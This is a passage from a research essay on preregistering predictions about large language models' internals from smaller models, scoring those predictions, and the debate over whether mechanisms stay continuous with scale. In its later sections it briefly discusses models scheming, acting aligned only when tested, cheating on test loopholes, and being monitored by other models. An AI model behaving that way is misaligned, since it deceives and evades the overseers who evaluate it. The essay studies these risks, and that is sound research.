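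In the most demanding design, the researcher has no access to the target before she commits to a prediction. She can't fit a map yet, so she predicts the result of a procedure that someone will carry out later. For example, she might specify 256 prompts for building a refusal vector, a layer two-thirds of the way up and a strength of 1, and predict that refusals will fall by 40 to 60 percentage points. The procedure can include fitting a map, as long as she fixes the text and settings beforehand. Success would show that she can predict the size of an effect in a model she has never examined. She would still need the controls, and her prediction would have to beat the baseline of no change from the source.

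None of the studies above meets this standard, although Vitenko could have come fairly close. Tuning had given a strength of 0.75 for both the 8B and 30B models, with savings of about 30%. Vitenko could have fixed the strength at 0.75 for the 235B model and published an expected saving of 30% before running it. The saving would probably have been below 30%, since tuning later gave twice that strength for the 235B model.

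## Fixing the prediction in advance and scoring it

Preregistering a prediction means publishing it in a dated record, along with the method for checking it, before seeing the result. When the prediction is about the internals of a larger model, the method takes up most of the record, because a researcher can specify the number she expects and still have a lot of freedom in how she measures it.

The researcher has to fix in advance the target model, the task and its prompts, the matching criterion, the method for finding the circuit, a numerical interval, any exclusions, a baseline prediction and what will count as failure. Several of these are harder to specify than they sound.

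### Choices that change the answer

Even the target model's name can be ambiguous. Pythia-12B comes in two versions, one trained on text without duplicates, and *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, reports benchmark scores for both. Each model also has 154 checkpoints saved during training.

The prompts and the scoring rule can determine whether a model counts as having the ability. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that GPT-2 Small gets 92% of name-tracking sentences right. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that the same model ranks the right name first only 13% of the time, and above the repeated name only 57% of the time. It concludes that GPT-2 Small can't do the task and that models need about a billion parameters to do it reliably. The researcher therefore has to publish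 the exact sentences and say how she will score them.

She also has to publish the sentences she takes replacement activations from. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name with a random third name changes the task, because the model then only has to rank the right name above a random one.

For the matching criterion, one published rule is *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, part of an online framework for checking claims about circuits. It pairs heads by role and relative depth, then computes

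overlap = target heads with a partner in the source circuit / all heads in the target circuit.

An overlap above 70% means the circuit doesn't depend on scale, 40 to 70% means its core carries over, and below 30% means it is specific to one model size. The page gives no evidence for these cutoffs and no verdict for overlaps between 30 and 40%. The formula also penalizes larger target circuits. If the source circuit has 10 heads and the target circuit has 40, at most 10 target heads can have a partner of their own, so the overlap can't exceed 25%. The mechanism would then count as specific to one size even if every source head had a perfect counterpart. Dividing by the number of source heads would avoid this.

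A circuit's size depends on how much of the model's performance it has to preserve. Tigges and colleagues required 80%. Mueller and colleagues instead measured performance at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, so that the comparison doesn't depend on a single cutoff.

Excluding models is legitimate if the rule for doing so is set in advance and doesn't refer to the result. For example, a study could exclude any source model that prefers the right name in fewer than 90% of sentences. The evaluation-awareness study didn't meet this standard, because it excluded the Qwen2.5 family partly on the grounds that its trend looked anomalous.

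### Two precedents from small networks

Researchers have written down predictions about network internals before, but neither of the following cases involved predicting a larger model from a smaller one.

In May 2026 an independent researcher committed predictions about small transformers to a public code repository before training the models. The hypothesis was that a transformer represents a property of its input if and only if it needs that property to predict the next token. In a path through a maze, the next step depends on the current position and the goal but not on the starting cell. A probe for the starting cell should therefore do hardly any better on a trained model than on an untrained one. The researcher set the limit for this gap at 0.10, but the measured gap was 0.152, so the prediction failed.

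The researcher then weakened the hypothesis to allow for attention copying parts of the input forward whether or not the model needs them, and made two more predictions, about logs of requests to a web server. The first was that the size of the first request in a session would be present, with a gap of at least 0.10, because it is part of the input. The gap was 0.168, so this prediction passed. The second was that the running count of large responses would be absent, because it has to be computed and the model doesn't need it. This prediction failed, with a gap of 0.29. The count rises as a session goes on, so the probe might have been detecting the position in the session instead, but the gap was still 0.22 after the researcher controlled for position.

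The property predicted to be absent was thus easier to read than the one predicted to be present. The researcher also reports that the distance in the maze was absent, although it was predicted to be present, but the main table of results omits this. With that result included, one of the four predictions from successive versions of the hypothesis was correct, while guessing without any theory that every property would be present would have been correct for three.

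The researcher credits the copying idea with two successes, but one of them is the maze result that prompted it, which readers can tell only because the predictions are dated. The researcher also had no check that the maze model's steps were legal, so a defender of the hypothesis could say that the model hadn't learned the task well enough for a fair test. A registration should state how well the target has to perform before the prediction counts.

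The other precedent is from 2023, when Alex Turner's team studied a network that finds cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. Each member recorded predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight bias, and before publishing their results the team posted a list of questions for readers to answer too. Some had a clear test, such as the probability that a linear probe about halfway through the network would recover the cheese's position with over 70% accuracy. Others, such as whether "we will conclude" that the network combines at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner, depended on the team's own judgement, so the members would be scoring their own forecasts.

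The announcement has blanks for readers' answers but doesn't include the team's, so nobody can use it to work out how accurate the team was. Private predictions can still help researchers notice when a result surprises them, but other people can learn from those predictions only if the researchers publish their probabilities along with the questions.

### What chance would produce

A predicted circuit might pass its test because almost any circuit would. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) check for this by comparing a circuit with 100 random circuits from the same model. They run each circuit on its own and measure how closely its performance matches the full model's. The circuit passes if it beats at least 96 of the 100, which is enough to conclude, at the 5% significance level, that it beats at least 90% of random circuits.

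The easiest comparison is with random circuits of the same size. Larger random circuits make it harder, but the name-tracking circuit in GPT-2 Small still did better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. It failed all three stricter tests, however. For example, removing about 20% of its connections did not noticeably worsen its match to the model.

Tests that disable the circuit were less reliable. Disabling any of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models did more damage than disabling random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, this no longer held for the circuit that completes Python documentation. Disabling the name-tracking circuit alone did more damage than disabling the whole model. Shi and colleagues got this strange result when they replaced activations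 with those from another sentence, but not when they set them to zero. A researcher who doesn't fix the type of ablation in advance can therefore choose between quite different results afterwards.

Random controls also stop working if the circuit is too big. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines a group of 443 heads associated with induction, out of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. In 17 layers, the group contains more than half of the heads, so too few others remain to make a matching set. The closest control shared 222 heads with the group, and disabling it removed 90.5% of the model's gain on repeated text.

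Random circuits stand in for having no hypothesis. A more demanding comparison is with models that do the task differently, and it gives the researcher a rough measure of the test's severity. A false claim would probably fail a severe test, so she can try her prediction on models where she already believes the claim is false. For name tracking in Pythia, these could include GPT-2 Small, where the copy-suppression heads push against the right answer, and the larger Qwen2.5 models, where the most important head is in the first layer. If the prediction passes in six out of ten such models, passing in Pythia-12B is weak evidence for continuity, but if it passes in only one, the test is fairly severe.

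A correct prediction can also fail by bad luck, because a mechanism varies between training runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine extra training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs differ only in their initial random parameters and how the training text was shuffled into batches. At the end of training, two runs of the same size agreed only moderately on two multiple-choice benchmarks, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the ten runs at 410M were outliers in accuracy, and their loss spiked during training.

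The researcher can use these runs to set a noise floor. Suppose that the depth of the most important head has a standard deviation of 0.06 between runs of the same size. If she predicts a depth within 0.05 of some value, she will be wrong about 40% of the time even if that value is exactly the average. She therefore has to widen the interval or give her prediction a probability of no more than about 60%.

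There are no extra runs above 410M, so she has to guess the noise for a 12B model from much smaller ones. She also can't easily tell whether the 12B run is an outlier. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify the two abnormal 410M runs from statistics of their parameters, even with a method fitted to smaller models, but they first standardized those statistics across the ten runs. She can't do that for Pythia-12B, which has only one run with this recipe and data.

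### Sealing Pythia-12B

A researcher could run the test with the Pythia models by using the five sizes from 160M to 2.8B to predict the internals of the 12B model. She would register her predictions before examining the 12B model.

The researcher first has to check whether anyone has already studied the internals of Pythia-12B. Tigges and colleagues measured how well it tracks names but didn't look for the circuit that does this. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" in models of up to 12 billion parameters, including Pythia models. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) patched activations in Pythia-12B to stop planted text from interfering with its answers, which raised its accuracy from 15.5% to 97.5%. It also found, across 18 models, that middle layers process a question and late layers fetch the answer from the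 text. Anyone who has read that paper already has some reason to expect the name-copying heads fairly late in the model.

None of this work describes a name-tracking circuit in Pythia-12B. She should still search again on the day she registers, and list what she searched for. She can rehearse on Pythia-6.9B to find mistakes in her code, but it is less suitable as a target because Venkatesh has already disabled its heads one at a time on this task.

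Her registration might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Pythia-12B, standard version, final checkpoint |
| Prompts | 1,000 published sentences, half for choosing heads and half for measuring effects; in the replacement sentences, the other name is repeated |
| Matching criterion | Name movers attend from the last token to the right name and raise its score; copy-suppression heads attend to a name and lower its score |
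| Method | The search that Tigges and colleagues used, with their 80% threshold and a limit of 5% of all connections |
| Exclusions | Source models that prefer the right name in fewer than 90% of sentences |
| Minimum performance | The same 90% for the target; otherwise the test is void |
| Baseline | The value in Pythia-2.8B; for circuit size, the same share of heads |
| Failure | Any value outside the interval; if the search finds no circuit, the first three predictions fail |

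The exclusion rule might require her to drop a source model. In Venkatesh's test, Pythia-160M's score for the right name was on average only 0.29 higher than its score for the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 57 to 43 in favor of the right name.

She then makes four predictions:

1. Name movers and copy-suppression heads together supply at least 70% of the direct effect of all heads on the answer.
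2. The name mover with the largest direct effect is between 0.45 and 0.60 of the way up, which means layers 17 to 21 of 36.
3. The circuit includes between 130 and 180 of the model's 1,440 attention heads.
4. Disabling the head from prediction 2 removes 35 to 60% of the model's preference for the right name, and more than disabling at least 95 of 100 random heads from nearby layers does.

The first is her test of mechanistic continuity, and it is based on the shares that Tigges and colleagues measured in the smaller models. The others test only whether she can predict details.

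Prediction 2 has to specify one head because a single model can have name movers at different depths. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the four that Tigges and colleagues identified in Pythia-160M. They range from layer 8 to layer 10 of 12, or 0.67 to 0.83 of the way up.

Venkatesh's figures are a rough guide for prediction 4. Disabling the most important head removed about 37% of the preference in Pythia-160M, 57% in the 1.4B model and 46% in the 6.9B model. The head that looks most important on a small sample probably ranks first partly by luck, so she chooses the head using half of her sentences and measures its effect on the other half.

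She uploads the predictions and the code to a service that dates the files itself, because the date on a commit to a code repository comes from the author's own computer. Someone else then runs the code on the 12B model and publishes all four results.

### Scoring the four predictions

She also gives each prediction a probability, so that a confident mistake costs her more than a hesitant one. The Brier score does this by averaging the squared errors of the probabilities,

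B = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²,

where n is the number of predictions, p is the probability she gave, and o is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating doesn't pay. If she believes that a prediction has a 70% chance of coming true but writes down q, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest when q is 0.7.

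The baseline also needs probabilities, which she can calculate by a fixed rule. Her five source sizes give four changes in the measured value from one size to the next. For each prediction, she applies each change to the 2.8B value and counts how many of the results fall within her interval. She then adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, so that the probability is never 0 or 1. Four hits out of four give 5/6, or 83%. The rule is crude, partly because the jump from 2.8B to 12B is larger than any of the four steps between source sizes, but it requires no understanding of the circuit.

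All the figures in this table are invented:

| Prediction | Her probability | Baseline | Result | Her penalty | Baseline's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of at least 70% | 85% | 83% | 78%, hit | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Depth of 0.45 to 0.60 | 60% | 50% | 0.69, miss | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 130 to 180 heads | 70% | 33% | 141, hit | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Effect of 35 to 60% | 65% | 50% | 41%, hit | 0.12 | 0.25 |
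| Average | | | | 0.149 | 0.243 |

She beats the baseline, but nearly all of her lead comes from the size of the circuit. If it had contained 125 heads instead of 141, she would have scored 0.249 and the baseline 0.160. Four predictions are far too few to show that she is the better forecaster. She could make the same four for other tasks, such as verb agreement, but they would all be about one model, and a single oddity in its training could spoil many of them.

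She and the baseline assigned almost the same probability to the first prediction, the one that tests continuity, so it hardly affects the comparison between them. Her overall score therefore mostly measures how well she predicts details. If the first prediction turns out to be correct, how much that should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was under rival views.

The score also ignores how close a miss was. A depth of 0.61 would have lowered her score as much as 0.95. Turner's team partly addressed this kind of problem by asking for separate probabilities that an edit could reduce how often the network reached the cheese by 50, 70, 90 and 99%. A forecaster could then be wrong about one threshold and still get credit for the others.

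### Choosing a target nobody has seen

The Pythia-12B test is inexpensive, and anyone with suitable hardware can repeat it. The hardware requirement matters, since *The Communication Map of a Transformer* has no head-ablation results even for Pythia-6.9B because of hardware limits. The models share their training data and much of their training recipe, so a failed prediction is probably related to size. But the weights have been public for years, so the researcher can't prove to a skeptic that she didn't examine them before making her prediction.

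She avoids this problem if she registers predictions about an open model that a developer has announced but not yet released, because nobody outside the company can have examined it. But a new model usually differs from its predecessors in more than size. If the developer has also changed the training data or the type of attention, a prediction could fail because of those changes rather than the change in size. She needs to say in advance which changes would void the test, and she may have only days between learning the model's specifications and its release.

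The third option is to test the predictions on an unreleased model inside a laboratory. The researcher gives her predictions to an outside organization and publishes only a hash, a short code computed from the prediction file that would no longer match if she edited the file. The laboratory runs her measurement code without knowing what she predicted, and the outside organization scores the predictions. Mueller and colleagues use a similar separation for their benchmark. They keep a private test set, with names that don't appear in the public data, and they themselves evaluate the circuits that researchers submit.

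Only this arrangement would test the most capable models before release, when a developer could still act on the result. It also requires the most trust. The researcher needs access to smaller models trained with the same recipe, which the laboratory may not want to share. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement or investigate why a prediction failed. The laboratory might prefer not to publish an embarrassing result, so all three parties have to agree before the test that the outside organization will publish the score regardless of the result.

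## Why these tests are rarely run

A narrow search has so far found no dated, public prediction of a larger language model's internals made from smaller models. The search was a single query, for papers from 2025 onward, on the preprint server where most machine learning papers first appear. It didn't cover system cards, the documents AI companies publish about their new models, so a system card from 2025 or 2026 could contain such a prediction. Company researchers could also have made predictions they never published.

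*From Plato to Aristotle* comes closest to predicting a large model's internals from small ones. In LLaMA-1, an older model family from Meta, one similarity score rose with model size, with a trend of 0.68. Correcting the score for chance agreement changed the trend to −0.85, and the team predicted this drop from measurements of each model on its own. The team also preregistered other tests, and reports that trained networks contradicted several of its predictions. But it appears to have needed measurements from inside each large model before it could predict anything about that model.

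Two of the curve-fitting studies, by Wortsman and colleagues and by Wu and Wei, did make predictions from smaller models, but neither cites a dated public record of them.

### Models and access

One explanation is a shortage of suitable models. Sharkey and colleagues note that interpretability researchers haven't settled on standard networks to study, as geneticists did on the fruit fly. Ideally, such a network would be open, cheap to run and representative of other systems, with public training data, a repeatable training process and several versions trained from different random seeds. Pythia comes close, but only its models up to 410 million parameters have versions trained from extra seeds. Families such as Llama and Qwen include larger models, but their training data isn't public, so a researcher can't easily tell whether a failed prediction is due to size or some other difference.

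This shortage limits what anyone could conclude from a successful test, but it doesn't explain why nobody seems to have tried the test on Pythia-12B, which has been publicly available since 2023.

The companies that make the most capable models keep the weights private, so outsiders can't examine the internals. That is enough to explain the lack of outside tests on those models. The companies' own researchers have access to both small and large models, but they may be reluctant to publish details of either.

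### Changing methods

A prediction about a circuit depends on the method used to find it, and researchers keep changing their methods. Some circuits are made of attention heads and MLPs, and others of features from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many parts, few of them active at once. Sharkey and colleagues consider both kinds of unit flawed. They also report that measures of how faithfully a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour depend on the ablation method, and that different approaches have explained the same phenomenon differently.

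If the researcher registers her code, nobody can dispute what would count as success. But by the time someone runs the code on a new model, her colleagues may no longer think that attention heads are the right units, in which case the result would be clear but no longer of interest to them. The field also has no agreed matching criterion, so a skeptic who dislikes the result can always say that she chose the wrong one.

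Researchers don't even agree on how well induction explains induction heads. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online discussion between researchers, one participant denies that these heads exist, at least as "heads that are well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction". The participants estimate that replacing the heads with a short program that only does induction would recover perhaps 10 to 20% of the performance lost by replacing their output with its average. One participant suspects that induction explains more in small models made only of attention layers than in big models.

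If that suspicion is right, a prediction that the larger model has induction heads could come true even as "induction" becomes a worse description of those heads. Predicting the share of performance that the program recovers would be a much stricter test.

### Incentives and the preregistration workshops

A failed prediction is a negative result, and machine learning conferences seldom reward those. *The pre-registration experiment*, the announcement of a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest such conferences, argues that researchers therefore often omit negative results, and that other groups waste time unknowingly repeating the same experiments.

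The workshop organizers tried to change this by having reviewers judge a study before anyone knew the results. According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the website for the 2021 workshop, researchers first submitted a question and an experimental plan. If reviewers accepted the plan, the researchers ran the experiments and submitted a full paper. A second review checked whether the researchers had made a good-faith attempt to complete the plan, and negative results were welcome.

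Pre-registration has worked on a small scale. A NeurIPS workshop piloted it in 2020 and produced a volume of 23 full papers. The organizers called the pilot successful and said they had received requests to repeat it (NeurIPS, *The pre-registration workshop*), and in 2021 they accepted ten proposals.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) said that the 2021 workshop and an earlier one on computer vision had "seemingly" not led to publications yet. This was wrong for at least the 2021 workshop, because the volume of results introduced in *Preface* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, 2022) includes at least two of the ten studies. One, *Benchmarking Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Thodoroff, Li and Lawrence, 2022), studied control programs in settings that keep changing while the program computes its next action. Another,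 *On Challenges in Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (Narayanan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022), studied how models can learn to handle new kinds of data when their training data has no labels.

None of the 33 titles from the two years mentions predicting a larger model from a smaller one. The closest are a paper on sparse regions in the internal representations of one type of language model and a proposal for evaluating methods that estimate which inputs a model relied on. The workshops show that researchers will complete preregistered studies when a venue offers to publish them whatever the result, but preregistration remained unusual in language research. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) described it as rarely discussed in the field and argued for reviewing studies before their results are known, as the workshops did.

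Incentives probably explain the lack of published failures better than they explain a lack of attempts. A correct prediction about a much larger model would be a new and positive result, and presumably easy to publish. But researchers who guessed wrong in private had little reason to mention it, so people may make these predictions more often than the literature suggests.

### Is it too early?

Some researchers would object that interpretability isn't ready for such tests. Søgaard and colleagues present the general case for and against preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The critic, Socart, points out that many projects begin with a wish to understand a model rather than with a hypothesis. He cites a study of a multilingual model, which found that knowledge transferred best between structurally similar languages, and asks how its researchers could have known in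 advance to look at structure. He also worries that if registered studies become easier to publish, supervisors will steer students away from exploratory work.

Zeny replies that exploratory work wouldn't need to be registered. This suits predictions across scale, because a researcher can explore small models freely and register only her claim about the large one. Another of Socart's examples even supports registering that claim. Zhao and Bethard found in 2020 that fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) changed the attention patterns of BERT, an older language model, to suit the task, but only in its smaller versions. A registered prediction that the larger versions would change in the same way would have failed, and the failure would have been informative.

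*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* raises a more serious problem, that current explanations may be too poor to be worth extending to larger models. The skeptics in that discussion would rather see work that tests the field's central hopes than work that "scales up mediocre-quality results". Researchers usually score an explanation by replacing part of a model with its average output and measuring how much of the lost performance the explanation recovers. The skeptics argue that GPT-2 Small is already most of the way to GPT-4 on this scale, so an explanation could account for 90% of GPT-4's performance and still cover nothing that GPT-4 does better than GPT-2 Small. One skeptic thinks an explanation would need to recover about 99%.

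Researchers may be able to use small models to predict only what large models have in common with them. A researcher could then make many successful predictions without learning anything about the abilities that make the larger model dangerous. A defender in the discussion replies that GPT-4's advantage over its predecessor probably comes from a few crucial places rather than from slight improvements everywhere. If so, researchers could concentrate on those places, but they still couldn't learn what they will find there by studying a small model that lacks the ability in question.

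I think this is a good reason to choose predictions carefully, but not to avoid them altogether. The skeptics also want research to have a clear argument for its eventual usefulness or to be "empirically grounded", and they say a field is healthier when people can evaluate its work in simple ways. Scoring predictions would give people a simple way to evaluate this work.

Researchers could get much of the benefit from held-out-scale tests, which use models they already have and require no registry or outside organization. Such a test would have shown that curves from the three smallest Qwen2.5 models fail to predict evaluation awareness in the larger ones. It doesn't reveal how many quantities and curves a researcher tried before finding one that worked. That weakness is usually acceptable in exploratory work, but the extra effort of a prospective prediction is easier to justify when a developer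 intends to use the result to decide whether a new model is safe.

### What the commitment and the check cost

Writing down a prediction takes little effort. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, predicted a transition at 0.435, give or take 0.03. The team wrote this in a file before collecting the data and recorded the file's timestamp and hash. It registered three items this way within five days. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), which reports a negative result in small language models, used plain text files in a public repository, much as the independent researcher did that year for predictions about small transformers.

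Commitments that take little effort to make can also be weak. The records in the first study were kept locally, so outsiders have to trust the team about the dates. In the second study, the team wrote a program to enforce registration but later found no evidence that it had ever run.

Checking a prediction takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. Sharkey and colleagues note that each intervention typically requires a separate run of the model, which can make testing every component impractical. The number of components and the computation per run both grow with model size. The table below gives rough estimates for a task with 500 sentences of 15 tokens each, based on two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token and a processor that performs 100 trillion useful operations a second.

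| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,440 |
| Time to disable each head in turn | 3 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Connections between components | about 11,000 | about 1.06 million |
| Time to remove each connection in turn | 5 minutes | 22 days |

Real runs would take longer, but the computing time for disabling heads in Pythia-12B is clearly manageable. Removing the connections one by one is impractical because it would take about 7,000 times as much computing time as in the small model. Researchers can estimate the effects of all connections much faster from gradients, but Sharkey and colleagues caution that these estimates are only approximate. Tigges and colleagues left out the two largest Pythia models to save compute, but they repeated their searches at many points in training, whereas testing a sealed prediction requires only the final model.

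Memory can be a greater obstacle than time, since the weights of a 12B model alone take up about 24 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format.

The check also takes a lot of skilled work. According to Sharkey and colleagues, after a search has found the important components, researchers guess what each one does, design an experiment to test the guess, and repeat this until they are satisfied. These researchers' papers usually present only the final description. Researchers in the field have often treated their hypotheses as conclusions, and Sharkey and colleagues give the time and mental effort required as one reason those hypotheses have been poorly tested. For a sealed prediction, the researcher has to turn all these judgements into code before she sees the target.

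AI agents could take over some of this work, but it's unclear how much effort they have saved in interpretability. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues judged that software could already search for circuits and draft descriptions of components, but that automating the whole process wouldn't yield satisfactory explanations because the methods weren't good enough. Agents have improved greatly since, so this judgement may be out of date. In 2026 Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits with an automated search, but they needed further experiments to tell whether the differences between those circuits mattered. A capable agent might save the most time by designing such experiments.

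AI agents can't give outsiders access to private weights, and they make selective reporting easier. A researcher whose agent runs 200 analyses overnight can report only the one that makes two models look alike, so dating predictions before the analyses matters more. An agent's skill is also hard to judge from its success on a famous circuit, because the agent may have seen the published result during training. The name-tracking circuit in Pythia-12B would be a fairer test, since nobody seems to have published it.

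## Which results should change a skeptic's mind

If the researcher's predictions come true in the sealed test on Pythia-12B, a skeptic should change her mind only if she expected them to fail. Several prominent skeptics of step-by-step development probably wouldn't have expected that.

### What the skeptics expect to break

Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote the study of which attention heads matter for in-context learning, argues in *Future ML Systems Will be Qualitatively Different* (2022) that increasing the quantity of something often produces qualitatively new behavior. For example, GPT-3's score on a standard translation measure rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters when the models were given only a few examples in the prompt. He dates four such shifts in AI to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concludes that trends will break more and more often. He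 admits that his list may favor recent cases, but offers to bet on more sharp transitions.

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger gives his interpretation of the beliefs of Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. On this account, the trend in how easy models are to understand changes direction twice as they grow. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Models then become clearer up to about human level, after which their concepts are still crisp but increasingly alien. If this is right, a prediction from a very small model could fail because that model's concepts are confused.

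Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a single, much more dangerous break, which he calls a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He thinks that at some point a system will start to do well in fields far from its training, such as bioengineering, but its good behaviour won't carry over. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think effectively, while nothing comparable pulls the system towards the goals its developers intended. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, but when humans became clever enough to understand this, they invented contraception instead of adopting that goal.

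In a second post that year, Soares applied this to tools for reading a model's internals. He imagines scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. By the time primates appear, the scientists have more or less decoded the visual cortex. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists' tools are suddenly of little use. Soares can therefore expect many successful predictions before the turn, so they do little to refute him.

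Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make an argument that doesn't require a sudden change. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish models that are too weak to kill everyone from those that could. Developers can safely test their methods only on the weaker models, but the methods have to work on the stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker named Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still stop him. Researchers can apply what they learn from the weaker models to the stronger ones only by relying on an "untested theory of how minds change".

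### Why others expect continuity

The computer scientist Boaz Barak answered the book in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In the discussion below the post, he pictures a sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more. Early models would run errands, later ones would manage a team, and eventually one might govern a real town. Barak finds it very unlikely that every model would hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually between generations, so people would see increasingly large failures long before a catastrophe.

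The replies mostly accept that progress may be gradual. One participant argues that even if models change continuously from one kind to the other, we still have to generalize between them. Another points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a difference between the test and the real conditions doesn't by itself show that generalization will fail. The difference matters if it affects what the machine has to do.

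By March 2026 Barak had some evidence from newer models. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, and that developers could use models to monitor other models because there was no very significant scheming. He added that this could change, and that if models did scheme, even measuring alignment would be hard. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, expected in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that models would become able to do alignment research through many incremental improvements, and that developers could adapt their safeguards along the way. He also wrote that nobody had solved how to align models whose actions people can't understand.

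In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope challenges the evolutionary analogy by arguing that the main architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates is probably scale. If so, the human brain is an enlarged version of the same design. But Soares could accept this point about architecture, since the scientists in his scenario lose track of what the brain is thinking rather than how it is built.

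Barak and Leike rely almost entirely on evidence about behaviour, which supports only behavioural continuity. Successful predictions of internals would therefore add evidence that the optimists' case now lacks, that internals are continuous too.

Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, holds a position between the two camps. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but says this is little evidence about the hard cases. At the start of 2024 he had put the chance of catastrophe from pretraining alone (learning to predict text) at 5 to 10%, and he has since lowered it to 1 to 5%. He worries most about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because it rewards acquiring resources and influence. He had put the chance of catastrophe from that kind of training at 20 to 25%, and thought developers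 had barely begun to do it.

### Where the views predict different things

A likelihood ratio measures how much a result favors one view over another:

ratio = chance of the result if continuity is true / chance of the result if discontinuity is true.

A skeptic updates by multiplying the odds she gave continuity before the result by this ratio. If she started with a 20% chance, her odds were 1 to 4, and a result with a ratio of 6 raises them to 6 to 4, or a 60% chance.

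The table applies this to three predictions. All the probabilities are invented for illustration, and the last two columns are for someone who starts at 20%.

| Prediction | If continuity is true | If discontinuity is true | Ratio if it passes | Ratio if it fails | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads appear again | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
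| An easy prediction | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 25% | 11% |
| A risky prediction | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.44 | 60% | 10% |

Both sides expect simple copying circuits to persist, so finding them again changes nobody's mind. About six easy successes would equal one risky success as evidence, but only if they were independent, and circuits in the same model usually aren't. The optimist has little more to lose from the risky prediction, because failing it weakens their case about as much as failing the easy one. This is Mayo's idea of severity expressed in numbers.

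Skeptics hold different views of discontinuity, though, and the 0.1 in the last row suits only those who expect a break between the source and the target. Steinhardt might give a risky prediction about a 12-billion-parameter model that low a chance of success. Soares might well give it 0.6, like the optimist, because he doesn't think such a model has reached the sharp left turn. The ratio for him would then be 1 whether the prediction succeeded or failed. To change a particular skeptic's mind, optimists therefore need to make predictions about the mechanisms and model sizes where that skeptic expects trouble.

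One test is to predict how a larger model will do a task that the source models can't do. Researchers might understand the parts of small models well enough to say how a larger one will combine them. The record is poor, since the correct letter heads in Chinchilla didn't work the way that knowledge of induction heads might have suggested. Such predictions are hard even if continuity is true. If a prediction had a 30% chance of passing under continuity and 5% under discontinuity, passing would again give a likelihood ratio of 6, but failing would give 0.74, which is only weak evidence against continuity.

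Hubinger's estimates point to mechanisms that form in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. Most of the circuits researchers have compared across scale form in pretraining, and the Pythia models have no post-training. A better test would be to apply the same reinforcement learning to models of several sizes and use the smaller ones to predict what changes inside the largest. For example, a researcher could find the components that small models use to notice that a programming test has a loophole, then predict how much less often the large model will cheat when she disables the corresponding components. The steering studies come closest to this, since post-training produces refusal and self-checking, but none predicted the size of an effect.

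Safety-relevant features are also good targets for prediction because skeptics have made claims about them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth reconstructs Yudkowsky's view as being that interpretability yields at best "weak correlative heuristics which won't generalize well". If that were true of the models being tested, a deception probe that kept its predicted accuracy through several generations would be somewhat surprising. Hubinger thinks a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but not clearly better at doing so without thinking about the test. That is a reason to look for evaluation awareness in the activations, although researchers are still far from predicting what they will find, as the failed scaling law for it shows.

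A researcher can also predict the model size at which a mechanism will change. For example, she might predict that function-vector heads will overtake induction heads in importance between 500 million and 2 billion parameters in a given suite of models. The range has to be specific to the suite because the size at which an ability appears varies with the training data, as Steinhardt notes in comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3.

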